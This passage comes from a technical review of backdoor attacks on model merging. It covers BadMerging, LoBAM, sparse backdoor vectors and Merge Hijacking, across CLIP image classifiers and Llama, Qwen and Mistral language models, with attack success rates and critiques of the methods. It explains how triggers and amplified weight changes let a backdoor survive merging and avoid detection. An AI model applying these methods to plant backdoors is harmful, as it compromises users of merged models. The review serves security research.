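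The attack was slightly weaker on the larger ViT-L/14. Zhang and colleagues reported that the ASR fell by about 8 to 10 percentage points, but their detailed results show drops of that size mainly for off-task attacks. On-task, the ASR fell from 98.14% to 94.53% under task arithmetic and stayed above 98% under the other four algorithms. Off-task, the drop ranged from about 3 points under TIES to about 10 under RegMean and Surgery. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger model is harder to attack.

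### The stop sign, or attacking someone else's task

Zhang and colleagues give an example of an off-task attack in which the attacker uploads a model for CIFAR100, a dataset with no traffic signs. A user merges this model with a clean model for German traffic signs, and the merged model then classifies a 120 km/h sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign.

Because all the models share one text encoder, the attacker knows exactly where the triggered picture's embedding has to go without seeing the traffic-sign model. The shared encoder also lets the backdoor fire in any task whose list of classes includes the target's name, whatever the dataset.

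The attacker doesn't know the other names on the list, though, and the model only picks the target if the triggered picture is closer to it than to all of them. BadMerging therefore makes the triggered picture closer to "stop sign" than to a large number of unrelated names, such as "apple" or "office", on the assumption that with enough random names, it will also be closer to "stop sign" than to the other names on the real list. The attacker also needs a few pictures of the target class, which are easy to find for a stop sign.

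Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which pulls triggered pictures as close to "stop sign" as possible and ignores all other names. Under task arithmetic, this attack worked just as well, but it lowered the merged model's clean accuracy by 4.68 percentage points because it produced abnormal similarity scores between pictures and names. Training "stop sign" against random names caused no measurable drop. An attacker who wants the model to pass a benchmark would care more about this difference than about a few points of ASR.

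With "stop sign" as the target, the ASR was 99.06% under task arithmetic and 92.88% under RegMean, the lowest of the five algorithms. Most of the off-task experiments used a harder target, the Acura RL, which the model had to pick out from 195 other cars with similar names. There the ASR was 96.28% under task arithmetic and 89.21% under RegMean. With another Acura model as the target it was 86.82%, so the usual summary of these results, "above 90%", slightly overstates them. Off-task triggers were a little larger, at 1.5% of the image.

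To check that the backdoor depends on the class name and not the dataset, Zhang and colleagues built four artificial tasks by mixing the Acura RL class with random classes from other datasets. The same malicious model had attack success rates between 95.77% and 97.55% on these tasks.

The base model is a poorer stand-in for the merged model in an off-task attack because one of the benign task vectors comes from the target task. That vector changes how the model tells cars apart, which the trigger has to override. In merges without the attacker's model, the tuned trigger produced the Acura RL on only 61.08% of pictures under task arithmetic, compared with 96.44% in the on-task case. Adding the backdoored model raised the off-task rate to 96.28%, so the malicious weights contribute noticeably more to the attack's success than in the on-task case.

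### Later re-tests

Two other groups have since run BadMerging, and both trained their own models. Pawlak and colleagues adapted the original code and Zhu and colleagues followed the official implementation, so neither study is a fully independent check of the method.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the off-task attack with the same six tasks and the Acura RL as the target. Under task arithmetic they got an ASR of 98.42%, slightly above the original. But even before any merge, the trigger made the clean car model classify 79.31% of pictures as the Acura RL. That model was only 64.05% accurate on cars, so it had probably not moved far from the base model and kept most of the base model's weakness to the trigger. The attack therefore mostly worked without the malicious model, which added about 19 percentage points.

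They also tested tasks that the attacker wasn't targeting. The traffic-sign task has no Acura class, so the trigger cannot make the model label a sign as an Acura, but it can still change the prediction. Adding the trigger changed the merged model's answer on 91.57% of traffic signs, compared with 49.46% for the separate traffic-sign model. Across the five tasks other than cars, it changed 69.64% of answers. Some of this may be due to a weak merge, because their merged model was only 43.05% accurate on clean traffic signs, against 75.36% in the original experiments, and uncertain predictions are easy to flip. Even so, the usual ASR understates the damage because it counts only pictures classified as the target class.

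Pawlak and colleagues repeated the on-task attack with merges of models for different tasks and merges of models for the same task. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over five target classes. The coefficient applies to every model in the merge.

| Merge | Coefficient | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different tasks | 0.2 | 99.92% | 99.89% |
| Six models, same task | 0.2 | 34.94% | 96.95% |
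| Ten models, same task | 0.1 | 27.29% | 84.01% |
| Ten models, same task, ViT-L/14 | 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.27% |

The re-test fully confirms the original result when the merged models do different tasks, but not when they all do the same task. Zhang and colleagues had reported that BadMerging stays above 90% in the same-task case, but the re-test found about a third of that on CIFAR100. The figures also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR100.

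Same-task merges should be harder for the attacker. In a merge of ten CIFAR100 models, nine clean task vectors push the merged model towards classifying CIFAR100 pictures by their content, with nine times the attacker's combined weight. The same effect held the tuned trigger to 18.2% in the original experiments, but here it comes from many models at once. It is less clear why the two groups got such different numbers. The re-test's CIFAR100 targets were five water mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale), which are harder to separate because they are similar, but the same targets gave 99.92% in the merge of different tasks, so the triggers may be a better explanation. Pawlak and colleagues describe theirs as tuned to the base model, which approximates a merge of different tasks well but a merge of CIFAR100 models poorly.

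The near-zero results on ViT-L/14 contrast sharply with the 94.53% that the original attack reached on the same architecture with different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the size of the trigger is the cause. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles before processing it, and the 22-pixel trigger fits inside one 32-pixel tile of the default model but has to spread over several 14-pixel tiles of ViT-L/14. Tile size can't be the whole reason, because Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.19% in a merge of different tasks on a model with 16-pixel tiles, which are also too small for the trigger.

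## LoBAM and backdoor vectors, or survival through a larger weight change

BadMerging survives a small merging coefficient mainly because its trigger already works on the base model. An attacker can also leave the trigger as it is and enlarge the malicious change to the weights, so that the backdoor still works after merging scales that change down. In the toy example, where an ordinary backdoor's margin was $-4 + 10c$, BadMerging raises the −4, and enlarging the weight change raises the 10.

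Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, came to this method after finding that BadMerging works poorly for an attacker who fine-tunes with LoRA.

### Why LoRA weakens the backdoor

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 leaves 16,000 numbers to learn instead of a million. LoRA therefore suits an attacker who has a large model and modest hardware.

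Yin and colleagues ran BadMerging on the CLIP model ViT-L/14 with both kinds of fine-tuning and merged each malicious model with five clean ones. The table gives the ASR after merging and the Euclidean distance between the malicious model's weights and the base model's.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, on-task | 98.56% | 46.78% | 57.33% | 58.62% |
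| ASR, off-task | 98.27% | 30.42% | 35.30% | 41.86% |
| Distance, on-task | 129.37 | 4.22 | 5.30 | 7.99 |
| Distance, off-task | 171.72 | 3.68 | 6.50 | 9.15 |

At rank 8, the on-task model had moved about a twenty-fourth as far from the base model as the fully fine-tuned one. Yin and colleagues suspect that this change is too small for the backdoor to survive the merge. That seems plausible, but distance is a rough guide to a backdoor's strength, because the ASR fell by less than half while the distance fell by 96%. Some of the remaining 57% probably comes from BadMerging's trigger, which relies little on the malicious weights. The trigger must rely on them more with ViT-L/14 than with the smaller ViT-B/32, where it nearly always worked in merges with no malicious model.

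### Amplifying what the clean model lacks

In LoBAM, the attacker fine-tunes the base model twice on the same task, once with the backdoor and once without, and uploads a combination of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{benign}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{malicious}} - \theta_{\text{benign}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the result is the malicious model. A larger $\lambda$ amplifies the difference between the malicious and benign models. Both models have learned the task, so the subtraction should cancel what they learned for it and leave the backdoor. Yin and colleagues base this approach on an earlier finding that, in malicious fine-tuning, some layers serve mainly the attack and others mainly the ordinary task.

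The cancellation is probably far from complete. As the previous section mentioned, Pawlak and colleagues measured cosine similarities of about 0.55 between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. If two task vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.55, the length of their difference is

$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.55} \approx 0.95,$$

so two clean models for the same task can differ from each other almost as much as either differs from the base model. Amplification enlarges these accidental differences together with the backdoor. LoRA models may agree more closely than the fully fine-tuned ones behind that figure, but they are unlikely to agree perfectly.

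Yin and colleagues also tried a cruder version, multiplying all the malicious model's weights by $\lambda$. The ASR fell below 1% once $\lambda$ exceeded 2, which they take as evidence that the attacker has to isolate the malicious part. However, this also enlarges the base model's weights, which are much larger than any change from fine-tuning, so the merged network probably stopped working. Enlarging only the malicious model's task vector would have been a fairer comparison.

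### LoBAM's results on images

The main experiments used ViT-L/14 and three groups of six tasks. The attacker fine-tuned with LoRA, while the five clean contributors used full fine-tuning. These are the on-task attack success rates for the group in which the attacker had CIFAR100, in per cent:

| Attack | Simple averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.35 | 1.86 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
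| Dynamic Backdoor | 1.26 | 2.57 | 1.34 | 2.82 |
| BadMerging | 53.78 | 57.33 | 46.97 | 36.02 |
| LoBAM | 98.69 | 99.40 | 98.12 | 74.51 |

Across all three groups, both on-task and off-task, LoBAM scored between 94.88% and 100% under the first three algorithms and between 71.43% and 89.92% under AdaMerging. That gap disappeared when the clean contributors also used LoRA, which suggests that their larger task vectors had weakened the backdoor. With eight models in the merge, LoBAM still scored between 92.37% and 98.94%.

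Because LoBAM used BadMerging's training, these results reflect both routes to survival. Yin and colleagues chose BadMerging because no other attack had a meaningful success rate after merging. Their experiments therefore don't show whether amplification alone could make an ordinary backdoor survive merging.

They also didn't report clean accuracy for either the uploaded model or the merged one. Zhu and colleagues later measured it for merged models. They repeated the off-task attack on ViT-B/32, with a make of car as the target, and got an ASR of 86.12%. The clean car model already gave the target on 54.33% of triggered pictures, so merging with the malicious model added about 32 percentage points.

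Clean accuracy in the merged model averaged 58.36%, compared with 80.99% for the separate models. On traffic signs it fell from 89.76% to 33.88%. There is no merge of clean models to compare these scores with, so the loss may have little to do with the attack. In the same study, accuracy fell almost as much in a merge with an ordinary BadMerging model, from 83.22% to 63.62%.

Amplification also moves the uploaded model further from the base model, which a user could notice. The clean models in Yin and colleagues' experiments had an average distance of 61.82 from the base model. A LoBAM model had a distance of 57.03 with $\lambda = 6$ and 158.45 with $\lambda = 15$. The ASR levelled off well before the largest values of $\lambda$, so an attacker has little reason to risk them.

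The malicious model's distance of 57.03 from the base model looks normal only compared with fully fine-tuned models. Yin and colleagues' LoRA models were less than 10 from the base model before amplification, so a model at 57 would stand out if all contributors used LoRA. Yin and colleagues also projected the weights of 60 clean and 20 malicious models into three dimensions and found no visible separation between them. This is weak evidence of stealth, since a projection chosen for plotting can easily hide a difference that a purpose-built detector would find.

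### The backdoor as a vector

The difference that LoBAM amplifies has had a name since October 2025, when Pawlak and colleagues called it a backdoor vector:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Both models have to start from the same base model and be trained on the same task. By definition, adding the whole vector to the clean model gives the backdoored model, and subtracting it from the backdoored model gives the clean one. It is more useful to study what happens when only part of the vector is added or subtracted, or when the vector is added to a different model.

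When Pawlak and colleagues added a backdoor vector to a clean model with increasing coefficients, the ASR rose steeply while clean accuracy stayed stable. A backdoor vector from one attack could also strengthen another attack. This worked well when the two triggers came from different training runs or were in different corners of the image, and less well when the attacks had different target classes or tasks. Subtracting a vector similarly weakens a related backdoor, and a later section covers a defence based on this.

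Adding a BadNets vector raised the ASR of a BadMerging attack, but adding a BadMerging vector barely raised the ASR of a BadNets attack. Similarly, a vector for a small trigger helped an attack with a larger trigger more than a vector for the larger trigger helped an attack with the small one.

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that backdoors share a common structure, citing cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 between BadMerging vectors, compared with about 0.55 between ordinary task vectors. But if two backdoor vectors subtract the same clean model, their cosine similarity will be about 0.5 even when the backdoors are unrelated, because both contain that model's accidental features with a minus sign. The transfer between attacks is better evidence because it is observed in the model's behavior.

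### Why several vectors make a stronger one

An attacker might get a cleaner backdoor vector by computing several vectors against different clean models and looking for what they have in common. Changes that belong to the backdoor should point the same way each time, while accidental differences between training runs should often change direction.

Pawlak and colleagues keep a weight's change only if all the vectors agree on its sign, and set the other changes to zero. They call the result a sparse backdoor vector. For example, if three vectors change one weight by +0.2, +0.3 and +0.1, and another by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, only the first weight keeps its change.

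Their pseudocode then adds the remaining changes instead of averaging them, so the first weight changes by +0.6. A sparse backdoor vector is therefore partly another form of amplification. For BadMerging in a merge of ten CIFAR100 models, the ASR was 27.29% with one vector, 55.09% with two, 79.68% with three and 97.21% with five. Plain averaging of the vectors gave only 27.56%. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because the ASR was 35.93% when Pawlak and colleagues kept the same number of changes but chose them at random.

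The table compares an ordinary backdoored model with one built from a sparse backdoor vector, using ViT-B/32 on CIFAR100. Each merge contained one malicious model. The coefficient was 0.2 for merges of six models and 0.1 for merges of ten. The last two columns give accuracy on clean images.

| Attack | Merge | ASR, ordinary | ASR, sparse vector | Accuracy, all models clean | Accuracy, sparse vector |
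|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Six different tasks | 2.04% | 100% | 66.93% | 65.66% |
| BadNets | Six models, same task | 0.25% | 100% | 89.43% | 88.93% |
| BadNets | Ten models, same task | 0.20% | 12.23% | 89.70% | 89.73% |
| BadMerging | Six different tasks | 99.92% | 100% | 66.93% | 66.27% |
| BadMerging | Six models, same task | 34.94% | 100% | 89.43% | 89.20% |
| BadMerging | Ten models, same task | 27.29% | 97.21% | 89.70% | 89.69% |

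The BadNets rows provide the test missing from *LoBAM*. Their trigger is an arbitrary pattern with no special effect on the base model, so any backdoor effect that survives merging comes from the malicious weights. In merges of six models, a backdoor that had almost vanished worked on every picture. With ten models and half the coefficient, it mostly failed again. A threshold like the one in the toy example would produce these results.

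The size of the gain depended on the model. On ConvNeXt, an image encoder with a different design, the sparse versions of both attacks reached at least 99.5% in merges of ten models. On ViT-L/14, the sparse BadNets attack reached 17.06% on CIFAR100 and 81.86% on ImageNet100.

All of these experiments use CLIP-like image classifiers, so their results can't support claims about language models. Pawlak and colleagues list language models among the topics still to be explored.

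### Is open access to the base model the root of the problem?

Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. An inherent trigger, such as BadMerging's, exploits a weakness that the base model already has. An injected trigger, such as BadNets', has no effect on the base model, and only the backdoored model learns to respond to it.

Pawlak and colleagues trace the threat in model merging to the fact that everyone can inspect the base model's weights. Contributors need those weights to fine-tune compatible models, and an attacker can use them to search for an inherent trigger. When the researchers merged clean models for different tasks, inherent triggers kept working as the number of models grew. Injected triggers had no effect in these merges because none of the models was backdoored.

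This explains BadMerging well. Withdrawing access to the base model would also end the kind of merging that people do now, so the weakness would have to be fixed in the base model itself.

But their own results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. With an injected trigger, the sparse BadNets attack reached 100% in merges of six models. A base model with no exploitable weaknesses would have made no obvious difference to that attack, although the attacker would still have needed its weights for fine-tuning. The attack succeeds because contributors can upload a task vector of any size, and the merge adds it with no check on its purpose.

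### The price of amplification

Doubling the backdoor's contribution in the toy example changes the margin from $-4 + 10c$ to $-4 + 20c$, which lowers the coefficient at which the backdoor starts to work from 0.4 to 0.2. Amplifying the contribution by a factor of $a$ lowers this threshold to $0.4/a$, so in theory the attacker can make the backdoor work at any coefficient above zero.

The same factor multiplies every side effect. Take a clean picture that the model would classify correctly with a margin of +3, and suppose that the unamplified backdoor lowers this margin by 1 at full weight. In a model with coefficient $c$, the margin on the clean picture is then $3 - ac$. (As before, the numbers are made up.)

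| Amplification | Coefficient needed | Triggered picture, merge at 0.3 | Clean picture, merge at 0.3 | Clean picture, contributed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 | +2.7 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +2 | +2.4 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | +8 | +1.8 | −1 |

At an amplification of 4, the merged model still classifies the clean picture correctly, because merging scales down the side effect along with the backdoor. The model that the attacker uploads misclassifies the picture, because its coefficient is 1 and the side effect stays at full strength. Amplification therefore damages the uploaded model more than the merged one, and a user can test for that damage before merging.

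In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors slightly lowered the merged model's clean accuracy. In the merge of six different tasks, an ordinary BadNets model lowered it by 0.05 percentage points and the sparse version by 1.27. The sparse model that the attacker contributes carries five times as much of the malicious change as the merged model does, so it may well have lost more accuracy.

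An attacker who relies on amplification still has to guess the merging coefficient the user will choose. If the amplification factor is too small, the backdoor fades as usual. If it is large and the user merges with a coefficient of 1, as Hitit and colleagues did, the merged model receives the whole amplified change and makes the same mistakes on clean inputs as the model the attacker contributed.

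## Why the first attacks were built for image classifiers

BadMerging, LoBAM and the sparse backdoor vectors were all tested on CLIP, although people were already merging language models when the first of these attacks appeared. Researchers chose CLIP because most of the merging research they could build on used it, and because some of its properties make a backdoor easier to design. The first reason probably mattered more, since text classifiers share several of those properties and nobody chose them for the first attack.

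### A ready-made test bench

Zhang and colleagues write that they followed almost all existing work on merging in using CLIP-like models. They cite six papers, including the ones that introduced task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging. They took the three sizes of CLIP, the split of each dataset into training and test images, the training settings and the usual coefficient of 0.3 from this work. Reusing this setup saved effort and made the results easier to interpret. Other groups had already shown that clean merges work well under these conditions, so a badly made merge was unlikely to be the reason BadNets failed after merging.

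CLIP also suits merging research because one merged image encoder can handle every task. An older kind of image classifier has a separate output layer for each task, and researchers can't average a layer for 100 kinds of everyday object with one for 196 kinds of car. CLIP uses a list of class names instead of these layers.

Even so, "almost all" was an overstatement in 2024. RegMean, one of the algorithms Zhang and colleagues tested, comes from the 2022 paper *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*. Ilharco and colleagues had tried task arithmetic on text models, and Yu and colleagues had merged language models with 7 billion weights. The claim fits the narrower set of benchmarks for combining many different tasks in one model.

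Backdoor researchers also tended to work with images. Zhang and colleagues compared BadMerging mainly with attacks that put a patch on a picture, because patches were the more common kind of trigger. Their extra test of invisible triggers also used image attacks.

Later papers had a reason to keep the same setup, because a new attack has to beat the old one under the same conditions and a new defence has to stop the attacks that reviewers know. Yin and colleagues kept one malicious and five clean CLIP models, saying this allowed a fair comparison with earlier work. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues still used BadMerging and LoBAM as their two representative attacks on merging. In both, the attacker tries to make the merged model predict a target class.

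### What the attacks need from a classifier

Five properties of image classifiers made the attacker's work easier. For each property, the table lists which parts of each attack depend on it and whether an ordinary text classifier, such as the BERT models that Arora and colleagues merged, also has it.

| Property | What depends on it in BadMerging | What depends on it in LoBAM | Shared by text classifiers? |
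|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen text encoder | Off-task attack; a target region that stays in place | Off-task attack | Usually not |
| Continuous pixels | Tuned trigger; altered sample pictures in the off-task attack | Only the trigger it takes from BadMerging | No |
| One choice from a fixed list | Interpolation loss; tolerance of other task vectors | Tolerance of the side effects of amplification | Yes |
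| Success counted in labels | Measurement only | Measurement only | Yes |
| Small models | Full fine-tuning | Very little, since it uses LoRA | Often |

People who fine-tune CLIP freeze its text encoder because earlier work found that training it brought no benefit, took more computation and made the model worse at handling new lists of classes.

The off-task attack depends on class-name embeddings staying fixed, because it targets the embedding of a class from someone else's task. With CIFAR100 as the attacker's own task and models merged by task arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.98% for "cabin" in a scene dataset, 99.96% for "forest" in a satellite image dataset and 99.19% for "Bengal" in a pet dataset. Rates were slightly lower for cars and traffic signs, which they attributed to similar class names, such as "120 kph limit" and "80 kph limit",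 having embeddings that lie close together.

A frozen text encoder also helps the on-task attack. BadMerging keeps a triggered image's embedding inside the target region at every merging coefficient. The class-name embeddings set that region's borders, so when the text encoder is frozen, merging moves only the image's embedding. If contributors also trained the text encoder, both the embedding and the borders would move by amounts the attacker couldn't know in advance.

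Losing this property may matter less for language models than one would expect. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same target output for every task and doesn't need to know what answers another contributor's task allows.

BadMerging's trigger works on the base model because the attacker can tune it by gradient, which means calculating how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the target class's score and then making many such changes. The trigger is a 22-by-22-pixel patch with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can adjust 1,452 numbers in very small steps. If the trigger is a rare word, the attacker can only swap it for another word, because there is nothing halfway between two words. *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues' later paper on attacking language models, notes that small changes to raw text are not well defined.

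The off-task version of BadMerging relies a second time on pixels being continuous. The attacker has only a few pictures of the target class, and they are of little use for tuning a trigger because the model already puts them in that class. Zhang and colleagues therefore alter the pictures imperceptibly so that the model misclassifies them until the trigger is added. This step raised the average ASR over three merging algorithms from 59.4% to 96.5% for "cabin", but only from 88.2% to 91.4% for the Acura RL, so its importance depends heavily on the target.

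LoBAM amplifies weights, and Pawlak and colleagues showed with sparse BadNets vectors that this does not require a particular kind of trigger. LoBAM's published results still depend partly on triggers with tuned pixels, because Yin and colleagues used BadMerging's training throughout.

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so its answer changes only when another class overtakes the one with the highest score. In a made-up example, a picture containing the backdoor trigger scores 0.31 for "stop sign" and 0.27 for the next class. If merging changes every score by less than 0.02, the classifier still answers "stop sign", because that score stays above 0.29 and every other score stays below it.

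BadMerging depends on this tolerance because the attacker doesn't know which other task vectors the merge will include. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who knew all of them in advance would raise the off-task attack success rate only from 96.28% to 97.93%. LoBAM depends on the same tolerance because amplification has side effects, which do no visible harm as long as the correct class still scores highest on clean images.

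The interpolation loss depends more directly on the list of class names. It mixes two embeddings of the same picture and compares the result with every name on the list, so it needs a single embedding that determines the whole answer and a set of classes to score. A language model's written answer has no close equivalent of either.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang et al.) describes classifiers as robust to changes in their weights because they have a fixed set of labels with fairly coarse boundaries between them. This is also true of text classifiers, so it helps explain why researchers started with classifiers, but not why they started with images.

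A program can count how often a classifier picks the target class without interpreting its output, which makes it easy to test many combinations of tasks and merging algorithms. Neither attack needs this property to work, and it isn't unique to classifiers. A program can also check whether a language model wrote one fixed text, and *RogueMerge* scores its backdoors by exact match. Scoring is harder when many different answers would count as a success. For attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, *RogueMerge* uses a second model to judge the answers.

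BadMerging fully fine-tunes the attacker's image encoder, which is practical because its default encoder, ViT-B/32, is small. Yin and colleagues considered full fine-tuning a burden with the larger ViT-L/14, so they used LoRA. Llama-3-8B, a modest language model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights, more than ten times as many as ViT-L/14.

The attacks may also succeed more easily on small models. BadMerging was somewhat weaker on ViT-L/14, the largest of the three versions of CLIP tested. So was LoBAM under AdaMerging, although its attack success rate was at least 97.59% on the two smaller versions. Size can't be the only cause, because LoBAM's weakness on ViT-L/14 disappeared when the clean contributors also used LoRA. Results from three sizes of one image model are a poor basis for predicting how a much larger language model would behave.

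BadMerging depends on the image-classifier setting much more than LoBAM does. *RogueMerge* adapted LoBAM as a baseline but left out BadMerging as "incompatible with generative attack objectives". Zhang, *RogueMerge*'s first author, had suggested with colleagues in 2024 that BadMerging's two-stage design could extend to models that generate text. These positions are compatible. The idea of a trigger that works both with and without the attacker's weights makes sense for any model, but BadMerging's methods for achieving it were designed for images and class names.

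### Text backdoors before 2024

Researchers already knew how to put backdoors in text models when BadMerging appeared. *BadNL*, which Zhang and colleagues cite, attacked text models in 2021. *Hidden Killer*, from the same year, used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger instead of a particular word. Arora and colleagues had also already merged backdoored text classifiers. The decision to attack CLIP first is therefore arguably weak evidence about which kinds of model are most at risk.

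The objection is right about the choice of CLIP, since only two of the five properties in the table, the frozen text encoder and the continuous pixels, clearly separate it from a text classifier. A researcher who wanted a small model with a fixed list of answers could have used BERT. Arora and colleagues had five text backdoors ready to test on it, but they used them to study a defence, and nobody seems to have asked at that point how an attacker might adapt.

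The older text attacks don't show that merged language models were in danger. Their designers assumed that the backdoored model would be used without merging, and most of the backdoors Arora and colleagues tested faded once the merge included enough other models. Before 2025, there was good evidence that a backdoor could survive merging in CLIP models, but almost none either way on whether a backdoor designed to survive merging would do so in a language model.

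### Where people merge models

The risk also depends on which models people merge, and the available evidence points to language models. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged derivatives on Hugging Face. *RogueMerge* (Zhang and colleagues) states that merged models consistently top the Open LLM Leaderboard and that companies such as Arcee AI now sell merging as a service. Developers also merge their own language models, as Liquid AI did in 2025.

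None of this measures use very well. The 160 derivatives all come from a single popular model, and many may have hardly any users. A high place on a leaderboard shows that merging can produce good scores, not that many people run the merged model. Researchers who publish an attack also have a reason to describe its target as important. Still, the count is direct evidence that people merge language models from a public platform and share the results. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues offer a comparable figure for CLIP classifiers.

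Yin and colleagues give people who customise diffusion models, which generate images, as an example of merging as standard practice. These models don't choose from a list of classes, so an attack that targets a class name doesn't carry over to them directly. CLIP classifiers may therefore be a minority of the models that people merge in practice, even among image models.

By late January 2024, a merged language model from Yu and colleagues ranked first in its size class on a public leaderboard. In May 2025, Yuan and colleagues published *Merge Hijacking*, which they present as the first backdoor attack on language model merging. The lack of published attacks between those dates is poor evidence that merged language models were safe, because the researchers who designed backdoors for merging were testing them on CLIP.

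## Tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral

In July 2025, Yuan and colleagues presented *Merge Hijacking*, a backdoor attack designed for merged language models, at the ACL computational linguistics conference. They compared it with BadNets, BadMerging and LoBAM, adapted to the same models, and this comparison is the main evidence that the image designs transfer poorly to text. The ordinary BadNets backdoor vanished after merging. LoBAM could survive merging but badly damaged the contributed model. The adapted version of BadMerging didn't work even before merging, so the comparison gives almost no information about that design.

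### One word as the target output

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B as base models, which have 7 to 8 billion weights each. In the standard merge, a user combines three models fine-tuned with LoRA. The attacker's model classifies whether two sentences have the same meaning (MRPC). One clean model classifies whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and the other detects hate speech in tweets (THSD).

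The trigger is a rare word somewhere in the prompt. When it appears, the model should output the single word "merging", whatever the task.

Yuan and colleagues merged the models with task arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. Model Breadcrumbs sets the largest and smallest changes in each task vector to zero. When they tested unequal coefficients, they treated 0.33 as the average, so each model probably had a coefficient of about one third in the standard merge. They used 500 test examples per task.

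The table gives the results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B merged with task arithmetic. The last four columns show clean performance. The MRPC scores before merging are calculated from the differences that Yuan and colleagues report.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | MRPC before | MRPC after | QNLI after | THSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.8 | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| BadNets | 100 | 0 | 77.2 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
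| BadMerging | 0 | 0 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| LoBAM, amplification 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, amplification 3.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 100 | 80.8 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

After merging, the success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to exactly 0% on every task, with every merging algorithm and all three base models. In the image experiments, about 5% of triggered pictures still reached the target class under task arithmetic, perhaps because the base model already placed them close to it. Ordinary prompts about two sentences don't bring a language model close to writing the target output, "merging", which would explain why the attack never succeeded here.

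The BadNets model still lowered the merged model's clean performance. On MRPC, the merge scored 68.2%, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean models. The gap was smaller on Mistral (71.6% compared with 77.6%) and Qwen (75.4% compared with 79.2%). Even if merging removes a backdoor, the user may end up with a model that performs worse on the attacker's task.

### BadMerging never got as far as the merge

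The adapted BadMerging had an ASR of 0% on all three base models before merging, so the 0% after merging is not evidence of whether a working backdoor would survive merging.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to BadMerging's interpolation loss, which they consider unsuitable for decoder-based models (those that, like Llama, write text token by token). This could well explain why the training failed, but it leaves open whether a BadMerging backdoor would survive a merge if someone managed to plant one in a language model.

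The adaptation also left out half of the original design, the trigger tuned to work on the base model. Yuan and colleagues kept the interpolation loss, using the language model's last hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes the next token) in place of image embeddings. They used the same rare word as in their other tests as the trigger, explaining that they don't consider the case where the user leaves the attacker's model out of the merge.

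That reason depends on a misunderstanding of what the tuned trigger does. Zhang and colleagues made the trigger work at a coefficient of zero so that it would also work at the small coefficients people use. At a coefficient of one third, the merged model is closer to the zero end, which Yuan and colleagues left untreated.

Something other than the missing tuned trigger must have caused the language model version's 0% ASR before merging. On CLIP, the interpolation loss without a tuned trigger still gave the contributed model an ASR of 100%, and the attack failed only after the merge.

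Clean performance also points to a training problem. The contributed BadMerging model scored 54.6% on MRPC with Llama, 68.4% with Mistral and 36.8% with Qwen, while the clean contributed models scored about 81% to 86%. Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%. Training had damaged the model's ordinary ability without teaching it the backdoor.

One possible cause is the way the loss mixes the attacker's model with the base model. The base model's share favours the ordinary answer, and the attacker's share has to outweigh it against every token in the vocabulary instead of a hundred class names. This is a guess, and an error in the adaptation could have had the same effect.

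A fair test of BadMerging would need a version that first reaches a high ASR in the contributed model, and a trigger that already makes the base model more likely to produce the target output. Such a trigger is harder to find among words than among pixels. Since *RogueMerge* did not test BadMerging, the claim that BadMerging fails on language models rests on a single simplified version whose backdoor never worked.

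### LoBAM survives, but the contributed model is visibly damaged

LoBAM is a better test of transfer because its backdoor always worked perfectly in the contributed model. Yuan and colleagues tried amplification factors of 2, to match their own attack's default, and 3.5, which they call LoBAM's optimal setting.

The table shows how much the result depended on the base model. All figures are percentages for task arithmetic, and the last three columns give clean performance on MRPC.

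| Base model | Amplification | ASR after merging | Contributed model | Merged model | Merge of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.5 | 100 | 0 | 50.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 2 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.5 | 100 | 17.8 | 61.4 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 87.6 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 | 100 | 0 | 60.2 | 77.6 |

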